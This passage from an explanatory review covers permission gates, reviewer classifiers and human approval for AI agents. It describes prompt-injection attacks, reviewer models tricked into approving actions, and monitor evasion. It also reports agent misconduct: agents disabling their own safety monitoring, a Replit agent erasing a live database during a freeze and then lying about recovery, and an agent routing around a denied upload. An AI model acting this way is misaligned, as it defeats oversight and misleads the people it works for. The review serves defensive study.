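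These replies answer part of the objection. They give good reason to expect a separate reviewer to be less lenient than the agent, but not to expect it to know what the user meant. The models in Yang's common test came from several companies, and with the original requests they allowed between 29% and 87% of the unauthorised actions. Even the setting that best separated authorised from unauthorised actions blocked 30% of the authorised ones and allowed 29% of the unauthorised ones. Replacing one model with another would not have solved the problem, because none of them had the missing information.

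Testers have also misled reviewer models into approving actions that users had not authorised. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems to give firm guarantees, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Both companies argue that it is often fair to compare these systems with users switching off every check. A reviewer that misses one overeager action in six is still a large improvement on having no checks. Anthropic concedes that it may be worse than having a user carefully read every command.

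### ToolFence: a reviewer for missing permissions only

*ToolFence*, a research system, gives the reviewer a smaller role. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and the list of tools, but no outside text, and writes a set of narrow permissions. For a request to pay BillPay $100, the permission specifies the payment tool, the recipient and the amount, and allows one use. Ordinary code then checks each call. If a malicious page gets the agent to pay Mallory instead, the code blocks the call because the recipient doesn't match, even though the tool and amount do. It also blocks a second payment to BillPay.

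Sometimes the agent needs to take a step that the first model did not provide for, such as searching a drive for a file the user asked it to send. The code cannot approve this step, so it passes the proposal to a separate judge model. If the judge approves, the system adds a permission for that exact step, and the agent must propose the call again so the code can check it. Text from a tool can supply a value, such as an account number from a bill the user named, but it can never create a permission.

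On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, *ToolFence* reduced the success rate of prompt injections from 21.2% to 0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Runs took 1.63 times as long as without it, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. *ToolFence* was much weaker on AgentLAB, where attacks unfold over many steps, reducing their success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%.

These tests measure resistance to hostile text, not overeagerness. For the branch clean-up, ToolFence would first need a model to guess what permissions "clean up old branches" implies, as Progent's model does. But the guess would be explicit before the agent acts, so a person could read "delete these 14 branches from the shared server, once" and correct it. That is harder when the interpretation is only implicit in a reviewer's verdict.

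### Changes since the spring of 2026

Auto mode began as a research preview on one of Anthropic's paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, describes several changes. The classifier should now never approve some actions, such as sending private code or secrets to outside services, even if the user asks. Before a push, it now receives information on whether the destination is public or private, and before a command that could discard unsaved work, it receives a list of the changes at stake. Anthropic still generally hides tool results from the classifier, but as a compromise, the harness supplies selected facts that the agent did not choose.

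Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested these changes with synthetic attacks. The false-negative rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, but Anthropic had seen some of them before making the changes. On a set Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version caught. If the old version also missed 12% of that set, the new one would miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unseen attacks.

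A prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs provides less evidence about the reviewer, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attempt on their own. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the latest Claude models ran with no permission checks. In Codex, Auto-review reduced the success rate from 19.03% without checks to 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

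Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans in August, citing a study of 1,053 paid testers among other evidence. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan. A user's "deny" rules still apply in auto mode, as they do in every other mode, and no "allow" rule can approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting a critical folder. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that a downloaded project cannot turn on auto mode through its own settings file.

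In the versions that Yang and colleagues tested in November, Claude Code's reviewer had also changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, and Codex's from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Luna. Codex's reviewer could still read shortened tool results and run read-only queries, while Claude Code's still could not read tool results. The error rates from March and April were therefore measured on older models, in designs that are still largely in use.

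### After a denial

A denial does not usually end the session, because if it did, even a false-positive rate of 0.4% would stop many long jobs. Both products give the agent the reason for the denial and tell it to look for a safer route, but not to use a workaround to reach the same result.

In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode denied this and asked the user what to do next. In Codex, the agent finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials. OpenAI also tells the agent when a review has timed out, because a timeout is not evidence that the action is unsafe.

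Both products also limit repeated attempts because, as with self-scores, each attempt gives a bad proposal another chance to be approved. Claude Code stops relying on the classifier after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, it ends the process. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The second limit is needed because any approval resets the count of consecutive denials.

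A user who disagrees with Auto-review can approve an action from a list of recent denials. This override covers only one retry of that exact action in the same context. The retry goes through the reviewer again, this time with the information that the user has approved the action. The reviewer can still deny it if the policy does not let users make that exception. Similarly, to carry out an action in Claude Code's strictest category, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

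## What human approval catches and misses

When neither rules nor a reviewer model can determine whether an action is allowed, the harness usually asks the user. This makes sense in the branch clean-up, because only the user knows whether "clean up old branches" was meant to include the shared server. But the answer is reliable only if the user understands the prompt, and the user may have already answered dozens that day.

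### What a permission prompt shows

For the clean-up, a typical approval prompt would show a git command with 14 branch names. The user would have to notice that the command acts on the shared server, which requires knowing git's syntax. The user would also need to know which branches are unmerged and whether anyone could restore them, but the command doesn't show either.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent run without approval prompts. In 31, the user approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

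Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the missing facts matter. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 proposed actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an outside auditor to receive "summary totals only", and the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The tool and the recipient are permitted, but the agent copied raw invoice rows into the file several steps earlier.

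People approved 55% of the forbidden actions when a conventional prompt gave them a short description of the action. Adding the exact arguments of the tool call reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. A fourth interface joined the facts in the log into one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and people using it approved 24%. Most of the measured benefit came from supplying the facts. The further drop from joining them could be due to chance, as only 20 people used each interface.

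The better prompts took longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 with the joined statement, so 100 prompts would take about 27 and 55 minutes respectively.

### Actions, plans and finished work

A person can also approve a plan before the agent starts or review the work afterwards. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge in some ways, since the user reads it once, in ordinary language, before the agent has spent time on the wrong approach. But a user who approves a plan for the clean-up has not yet seen the list of branches.

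Reviewers have the most evidence when the work is finished, but they can still miss many problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed six small tasks with a coding agent. The instructions warned that the visible checks covered only basic functionality, and in two of the tasks the agent's code contained a defect that those checks did not catch. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

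They fixed 51% of the hidden defects in the second half of the session, after seeing how their first solutions had performed, compared with 28% before. Practice may explain some of the improvement. A review after the results are known would also come too late to prevent branches from being deleted.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to be more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Reading the final code would not reveal that the agent had deleted something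 elsewhere while writing it.

### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic published the largest experiment on permission prompts in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

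The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the classifier approved. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, so a person who clicks through prompts in this way adds almost nothing as a second check.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention because they have to approve so much, could explain the drop. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who approve quickly. Fatigue within the session also cannot be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about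 83% of them even at the start. Many probably already had the habit of approving, or did not understand the command.

Other testers may have understood it and not cared, because none of their own files or projects were at stake. Approving a destructive command in a disposable environment is not obviously a mistake. Similar doubts apply to older research on automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none, when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies that did find it used paid online workers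 with no stake in the answer.

The choice of commands also favoured the classifier, which is good at recognising obvious danger. On the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues devised, it allowed 70% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed. Users might do better on those requests, because they know what they meant. Anthropic, which sells the product and was justifying a change to it, gives no false-positive rate for either side of the comparison. The rate matters because blocking every command would have scored 100%.

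Independent studies have found much higher blocking rates under different conditions:

| Study and prompt | Unacceptable actions among those shown | Share of them that people blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary permission prompt | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, plain description of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, joined statement | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

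Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who do not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the participants had asked for. People who meet a bad action every few prompts have reason to keep checking, and plain descriptions are easier to judge than shell commands. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most.

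Anthropic's result is good evidence that routine approval prompts are a weak safeguard when bad actions are rare and the person has little reason to care. It provides very little evidence about the kind of review Anthropic still recommends, such as an engineer spending ten minutes checking a single change to a live payment system.

### Prompts in everyday use

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many people click reflexively. They may well do so, but the rate alone does not prove it, because attentive and careless users can have the same approval rate. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, including 10 for unacceptable actions, and each refuses 30. The attentive user might refuse all 10, along with 20 harmless actions that they would rather do differently. The careless user, refusing at random, would on average catch less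 than one of the 10.

The difference between 3% and 39% is also weaker evidence than it looks. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while most individual commands are harmless steps towards something they have already agreed to.

Self-reports are more direct evidence. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. Most (77%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of working faster.

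Many users respond by switching the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that always allowed certain shell commands. Some rules permitted any command, and many more permitted every command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, including one that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no checks.

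These rules are a serious drawback of frequent prompts, because a user who gives up on answering prompts also loses protection against the rare dangerous command. The rules also make the 97% figure harder to interpret, since it covers only the prompts that people still receive. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

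Users can stop approving each action and still supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, although people who approve every action also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse a bad one before it runs. Interrupting also works only if the person is quick enough, and git can delete 14 branches in seconds.

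### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

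This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual and seven auto mode sessions would then contain serious harm, so auto mode would have the higher rate overall despite having the lower rate among flagged sessions. Anthropic does not report how often it flagged each kind. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill and in what they asked the agent to do.

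### Would fewer prompts help?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an approval gate can become less safe by sending more actions to a person. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent proposes four unacceptable actions in a day. One gate sends the user five actions, including three of the unacceptable ones, and the user blocks 80% of those three, or 2.4 on average. Another gate sends 500 actions, including all four unacceptable ones, but the user is tired and blocks only 10% of the four, or 0.4 on average.

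The argument is sound if attention falls that steeply, but Yan's experiment did not support it over a short session. In one group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to participants, including all seven that went beyond the request. These participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked 54% of the seven, while the group that saw everything blocked 60%. So even if a reviewer model detects every overstep, many can still go through if a person makes the final decision. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes may be too few to cause fatigue.

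Yan's third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the request, and the group as a whole blocked only 40% of such actions. People in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

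Some of these approvals were not mistakes. If the user is happy for the assistant to phone the airport, approving the call authorises it, even though the original request didn't mention it. But participants in the third group also approved 24 of 56 actions that, before the simulation, they had said the assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details or clicked without thinking, and the click alone doesn't show which.

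### Human oversight in EU law

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, so an agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while the branch clean-up would not.

The article, in the wording that Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal reproduce, requires that overseers be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation bias. It does not require a person to approve every action. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to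 support them.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

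Awareness may be the weakest of these requirements. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. A user can know about a danger in general without knowing which of the day's 200 prompts contains it.

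## How far one approval extends across steps, plans and sub-agents

An agent keeps working after a person approves its plan, and what it finds can change that plan. Suppose an agent that handles a firm's bills proposes to find the printer's March invoice, check it against the order, pay $1,200 to the account ending 4417, and mark the invoice as paid. The user approves this plan. During the check, the agent finds a later email in which the printer gives a new account, ending 9032.

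| What the agent does next | Does the approval still cover it? |
|---|---|
| Searches another folder for the order | Yes. The plan did not say where to look, and reading changes nothing. |
| Looks up earlier payments to the printer | Yes, as part of the check. |
| Pays $1,200 to 9032 | No. The user approved a different account. |
| Pays $1,200 to 4417 | On paper, yes. But the user had not seen the email, so the agent should ask first. |
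| Tries again after the payment times out | Only if it can establish that the first attempt failed, because the user approved one payment. |
| Marks the invoice as paid | Only if the payment went through. |

The agent may be right about the new account. Suppliers do change banks, but fraudsters send emails like this too, and in both cases the user should decide whom to pay. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture for people who build agents, states that an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state, "never a goal". Under that rule, approving the goal of paying the printer does not cover a new account number, even if the number seems like a detail. Requiring exact approval for every folder search would be too burdensome, so the lecture requires it only for consequential actions such as sending email or publishing grades. Reading and reversible local edits run automatically.

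OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

A harness can also fix the plan but let the agent change how it carries out each step. In *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), the host program turns the task into a fixed graph of permitted steps, each with its own tools and completion conditions. In the example, the agent could search a second folder but could not add a refund step. The graph would stop the payment to 9032 only if the payment step also fixed the recipient.

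Approvals also go out of date. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. Credentials usually expire after a fixed time, so they may still work after the user has cancelled the task.

### Tying an approval to one exact payment

European payment rules already deal with a version of this problem. When someone pays online, the bank must link the approval code to the amount and the payee, show both to the payer, and reject the code if either changes. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply the same idea to agents. Their procedure and UT Austin's are similar, and for the printer's invoice they come to roughly this:

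| Step | What the software does | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Writes down the tool, the amount, the account, the invoice number and the condition that the invoice is unpaid | The agent fills in the details after the user has said yes |
| Record a digest | Computes a short fingerprint of all of this, which changes if a single digit changes | The account number changes unnoticed |
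| Obtain approval | Shows the user the prepared payment and ties the "yes" to its digest and an expiry time | The user approves a vague description, or an old "yes" stays in force |
| Recheck | Computes the digest again and checks that the invoice is still unpaid | The firm pays a bill that a colleague settled an hour ago |
| Execute once | Marks the approval as used, then pays | A retry pays the printer twice |
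| Keep a receipt | Records the bank's response and links it to the approval | The agent reports a payment that never happened |

The part that runs after the user's approval is short:

```
require(now < approval.expires)              # for example, 15 minutes
require(digest(payment) == approval.digest)
require(invoice is still unpaid)
require(mark_used(approval))                 # succeeds only once
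receipt = execute(payment)
```

If a check fails, the software stops and prepares a new payment for the user to consider. UT Austin warns against extending the old approval to cover the new payment, and against treating a user's absence as consent. If the software marks the approval as used before paying, a failed payment needs a new approval, which is inconvenient but better than paying twice. If the reply to a review request is lost, repeating the same request in *ZeroGate* (2026) can retrieve the original signed answer, so the user need not decide again. This does not authorise a second action.

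The approver also has to see the prepared action, not just the agent's account of it. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers. The models refused 30% of the altered actions when they read only the agent's description, and 98% when they read a card that trusted software had generated from the prepared action. With the cards, they also refused 16% of the harmless actions, mostly because the researchers had put placeholder text where a real message or file would be. Without the refusals caused by placeholder text, they would have refused 2% of the harmless actions.

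People may benefit less, since seeing the exact arguments helped the human approvers in Hossain and colleagues' study only modestly.

Many software packages for building agents do not tie an approval to an exact action. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten of them. In eight approval mechanisms, they could measure whether the executed action matched the approved one. Three executed only what the person had approved, and a fourth did so unless someone altered its stored sessions. In the other four, the action could change between approval and execution. In five mechanisms, one approval could lead to two executions if the run went back to an earlier saved state. A careful developer can close several of these gaps. The audit did not cover Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

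Receipts matter because an agent's own report is weak evidence of what it did. UT Austin cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent on Replit, a coding platform, erased a live database during a declared freeze, then falsely said that it could not be restored. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs each receipt with a key that the model cannot read, so the model cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that never ran.

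Exact approval can be tedious. UT Austin gives students the example of an agent that has approval to publish grades for 120 people, but one score changes before it does. If one digest covers the whole batch, the approval lapses for all 120. With 120 separate digests, the other 119 approvals would remain valid, but somebody would have to approve 120 actions.

Kodathala and colleagues therefore let the user tick "allow similar" on a card. The resulting grant caps the amount, lets short free text vary, and fixes every other argument, always including the recipient. It expires after a set time or number of uses. In their simulations, such grants helped an attentive approver, who no longer had to spot a changed recipient in a later request. A careless approver did worse, letting 70% of such changes through instead of 30%, because one careless tick also approved later actions. The researchers assumed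 these approvers' error rates, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but do not measure how real people behave.

None of this makes the decision itself correct. If the email is a fraud and the user approves the payment to 9032, every step will work as designed and the money will go to the fraudster.

### SARA: what prompts an action and what authorises it

Users often can't supply every detail in advance. Someone who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice does not know the file's identifier, so the agent has to get it from a search. The same search result might contain a request to send a copy to a stranger. The identifier and the stranger's address both come from a tool result, but the user asked only for the report to go to Alice.

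*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes SARA, a gate that separates what prompted an action from what authorises it. It first turns the user's request into a contract listing the permitted kinds of effect, the operations, their targets, and any values the user gave. Nothing the agent reads later can widen this contract.

A separate model call, the probe, then reads each tool result. It receives the list of tools but not the user's goal, and determines whether the text on its own would prompt a particular action. An email address in a contact list is ordinary data, but in the sentence "forward the report to this address" it is a proposed recipient, so SARA records the tool, the argument and the value. The recorded text may be legitimate, since colleagues and suppliers often make such requests.

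Once the probe has found such a proposal, SARA fully reviews every later call that has an outside effect, until the task ends. It reviews a read or a search only if the call uses a tool that the probe has recorded and its arguments do not follow from the user's request. A call under full review must pass three checks:

1. The operation, target and scope fall within the contract.
2. The objects it depends on come from earlier calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded.
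3. Every argument has support from the user's request, from those earlier calls, or from a default that adds no authority.

Failed calls, refused calls and the agent's own statements do not count as evidence. SARA also labels the evidence by how each call ran. It labels results "data only" if the call skipped full review after the first proposal. These results can supply a file's identifier, for example, but cannot establish a new recipient or amount.

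Under the last rule, No-History-Promotion, a value that entered as part of a proposed action cannot gain authority by reappearing in the history. Suppose the printer's email says "please pay account 9032 from now on". The probe records 9032 as a proposed argument for the payment tool. The agent then saves the number in the firm's address book and later reads it back. The number now appears in the results of two successful calls, but both copies come from the same email, so it still needs support from the user's request.

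This could also block legitimate payments. Most invoices include a request to pay a particular account, so if the user says only "pay the March invoice", the probe may record the correct account as a proposal too.

The researchers tested SARA against planted instructions in four wordings, on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds as it works. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 15.8% to 0.06% on AgentDojo and from 16.1% to 0.17% on AgentDyn. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it fell from about 33% on AgentDojo and 31% on AgentDyn to 0.6% on both. In runs without attacks, SARA reduced task completion by 6 to 12 percentage points. CaMeL, the design that plans before it reads untrusted text, allowed slightly fewer successful attacks in three of the four settings but reduced task completion by 16 to 40 points.

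Removing one part at a time, with GPT-4o-mini, shows what each contributes. The task figures here come from runs under attack:

| Version | Attacks succeeding, AgentDojo | Attacks succeeding, AgentDyn | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SARA | 0.06% | 0.17% | 63.4% | 54.9% |
| Without the probe's record | 3.37% | 3.02% | 62.1% | 53.2% |
| Without the argument check | 2.49% | 2.73% | 64.5% | 56.5% |
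| Without No-History-Promotion | 0.65% | 0.75% | 64.8% | 54.6% |
| Without evidence from earlier calls | 0.00% | 0.12% | 53.5% | 42.1% |

The repetition rule matters in few cases. Removing it raised successful attacks on AgentDojo from about 2 to about 23 out of 3,528. Unlike SARA's other parts, the evidence record blocks no attacks, but without it SARA refuses many actions that legitimately depend on something the agent has looked up.

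SARA increased the amount of text the models had to read to 1.9 times the original on AgentDojo and 2.2 times on AgentDyn. Its checks took an average of 2.4 model calls per task on AgentDojo and 4.9 on AgentDyn, and the agent needed extra calls to replan after refusals.

The main results come from two small, old models and fixed attack wordings, so they may not carry over to stronger agents or to attackers who adapt. SARA also gives little protection against overeager actions, because full review starts only after a tool result contains a proposed action. In the branch clean-up, a plain list of branch names contains no such proposal, so SARA would let the agent delete all 14 branches without checking whether "clean up old branches" covered the shared server.

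### When one agent instructs another

Many agents hand parts of a task to sub-agents, each with its own conversation. The main agent writes the instruction, and the sub-agent receives it where a user's message would normally be. Suppose the main agent in the clean-up interprets the four-word request and tells a sub-agent to "delete these 14 branches from the shared server". Anyone who reads only the sub-agent's conversation will find a precise order that names every branch, and could mistake the main agent's guess for the user's decision.

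Anthropic designed auto mode with this problem in mind. Its classifier checks the instruction when the main agent delegates work, while the user's actual words are still in the record, and can block the delegation. The sub-agent's own tool calls then go through the usual checks. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews all of the sub-agent's actions, in case a prompt injection compromised it partway through. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results but does not withhold them.

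The outgoing check comes at the right moment, but it uses the same classifier that sometimes misreads a related remark as consent. If the check passes the instruction to delete 14 branches, later checks will find a clear order to delete them. The returning check can stop the main agent from relying on bad results, but it cannot restore the deleted branches.

A stricter safeguard is to let delegated authority shrink but never grow. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The main agent passes the booking to a sub-agent with a spending limit of $1,500. If the sub-agent finds a flight for $847, it may pay for it, but it may not spend $1,600 or book a flight to Osaka, even if the main agent tells it to.

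Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, turns the rule into a calculation that software outside the model performs at each handover. It combines the main agent's scope with the scope of the sub-agent's role:

```
resources              = main agent's ∩ role's
actions                = main agent's ∩ role's
kinds of data          = main agent's ∩ role's
forbidden combinations = main agent's ∪ role's
```

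A sub-agent has a permission only if both the main agent's scope and the sub-agent's role include it, and prohibitions from either apply. For example, if the main agent may list and delete branches on the user's machine, and a "branch cleaner" role may do so there and on the shared server, the sub-agent can work only on the user's machine. Muruaga also counts what the main agent has already used against the sub-agent's budget, since otherwise starting a sub-agent would reset the limit.

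Narrowing permissions at each handover works well when permissions are lists of resources and actions. It cannot determine whether the main agent understood the user, so an agent that misunderstood can still pass on permission to delete from the shared server if it already has that permission. Common platforms also don't yet narrow permissions. According to Surapani and colleagues, a helper agent in Amazon's Bedrock Agents runs under permissions attached to a role, not a reduced version of what the user delegated. Handovers between organisations are harder because the receiving side may not be able to verify that the permissions were narrowed. *AGENTCAP* (2026), which issues permissions for each request, leaves delegation between separately run agents to future work.

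### When permitted steps add up to something else

Checking every step does not control the total. Suppose a firm lets its agent spend up to $50 at a time without asking, and the agent makes 30 purchases of $45. Every purchase is within the limit, but together they cost $1,350. OpenAI similarly says that each step a long-running agent takes can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

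Kodathala and colleagues' system also limits totals over time. By default, it requires a new approval if a user's agent exceeds five actions (not counting reads) or $200 within ten minutes. A fifth purchase of $45 in that time would bring the total to $225, so it would need approval. But an agent that made only four such purchases every ten minutes could spend $8,640 in an eight-hour day without reaching the limit.

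A limit for the whole task would close this gap if every sub-agent drew on the same limit. If the main agent starts three sub-agents and gives each a separate limit of $1,500, they can spend $4,500 between them. A shared limit also doesn't determine which actions use it up. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of a limit of one message per run. If a prompt injection causes the agent to send a message first, the limit blocks the one the user wanted.

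Spending can be added up across steps, but information is harder to control because an agent may have permission to read a confidential report and to email a customer without having permission to tell the customer what the report contains. Muruaga's system keeps a record of the session and blocks forbidden combinations, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the firm. To test it, Muruaga inserted harmful calls directly into AgentDojo tasks, so the results did not depend on whether a model resisted making them. The success rate of data leaks fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four kinds of task.

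These rules reduced ordinary task completion by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the setting. Some loss is likely with rules this broad, because a ban on sending outside email after reading a confidential file also blocks harmless messages.

Muruaga's proof that no forbidden combination can occur assumes that someone has listed every such combination beforehand and that the system checks actions one at a time. Without the second condition, a firm that must always keep at least one of its three backups could lose them all. If three sub-agents each ask to delete a different backup at the same moment, each check will find two other backups and allow the deletion.

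*FactGate* (2026) counts how much data an agent has seen and limits the total, instead of approving each database query separately. In a pilot with a ten-row table of expenses, the agents first tried to list every row and were refused. The refusal added one step and did not make the answer less accurate. Because the table was so small, the pilot is only a first indication that such limits need not seriously harm an agent's work.

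Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of authorisation mechanisms against seven requirements. The requirement to limit combined effects was met least well, and no family covered it more than partially. Muruaga's system and *FactGate* can enforce a limit, but somebody still has to choose one that fits the task. This is easy for a flight to Tokyo, but it is much harder to decide how many customer records an agent should combine to find out why deliveries are late.

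## When an agent's self-review should stop or release an action

Suppose the user has allowed the agent to delete merged branches from the shared server. The agent still has to choose between deleting a particular branch at once and having someone check it first. The agent can reasonably base this choice on its self-assessment, because both options stay within what the user allowed.

### When to act without asking

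Let p be the probability that the action is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and C the cost of asking a reviewer who always answers correctly. Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and asking costs C, so the agent should act without asking when

```
(1 − p) × L < C,    which is the same as    p > 1 − C / L
```

In this example, losses are measured in minutes of people's time, and asking takes 2 minutes. If deleting the wrong branch wastes 5 minutes, because a colleague has a copy and can put it back, the confidence threshold for acting is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. If it destroys ten hours of work, the loss L is 600 minutes and the threshold is about 0.997. An agent that is 90% sure should go ahead in the first case and ask in the second.

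DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected loss if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, and that a consistent bias in either direction raises that loss. The bias can be large enough to reverse the decision. In one coding test, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished patches an average 73% chance of working, but only 35% worked. With L = 5, the agent's estimate puts the expected loss from acting at 0.27 × 5 = 1.35 minutes, so it acts. The expected loss at the true rate is 0.65 × 5 = 3.25 minutes, so it should have asked.

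With L = 600, the agent should ask under either figure. To act without asking, it would need to show that it is wrong less than once in 300 times. Being 95% confident of that error rate would take about 900 similar actions without a mistake. Few agents have such a record for any one kind of irreversible action, so in practice agents should always ask before taking one.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested how models make this choice. Eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then either acted on the prediction or passed the case to a person. The prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases of that kind. The accuracy at which a model was equally likely to act or pass the case on ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, which would usually pass the case on even if they were certain to be right.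 Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold.

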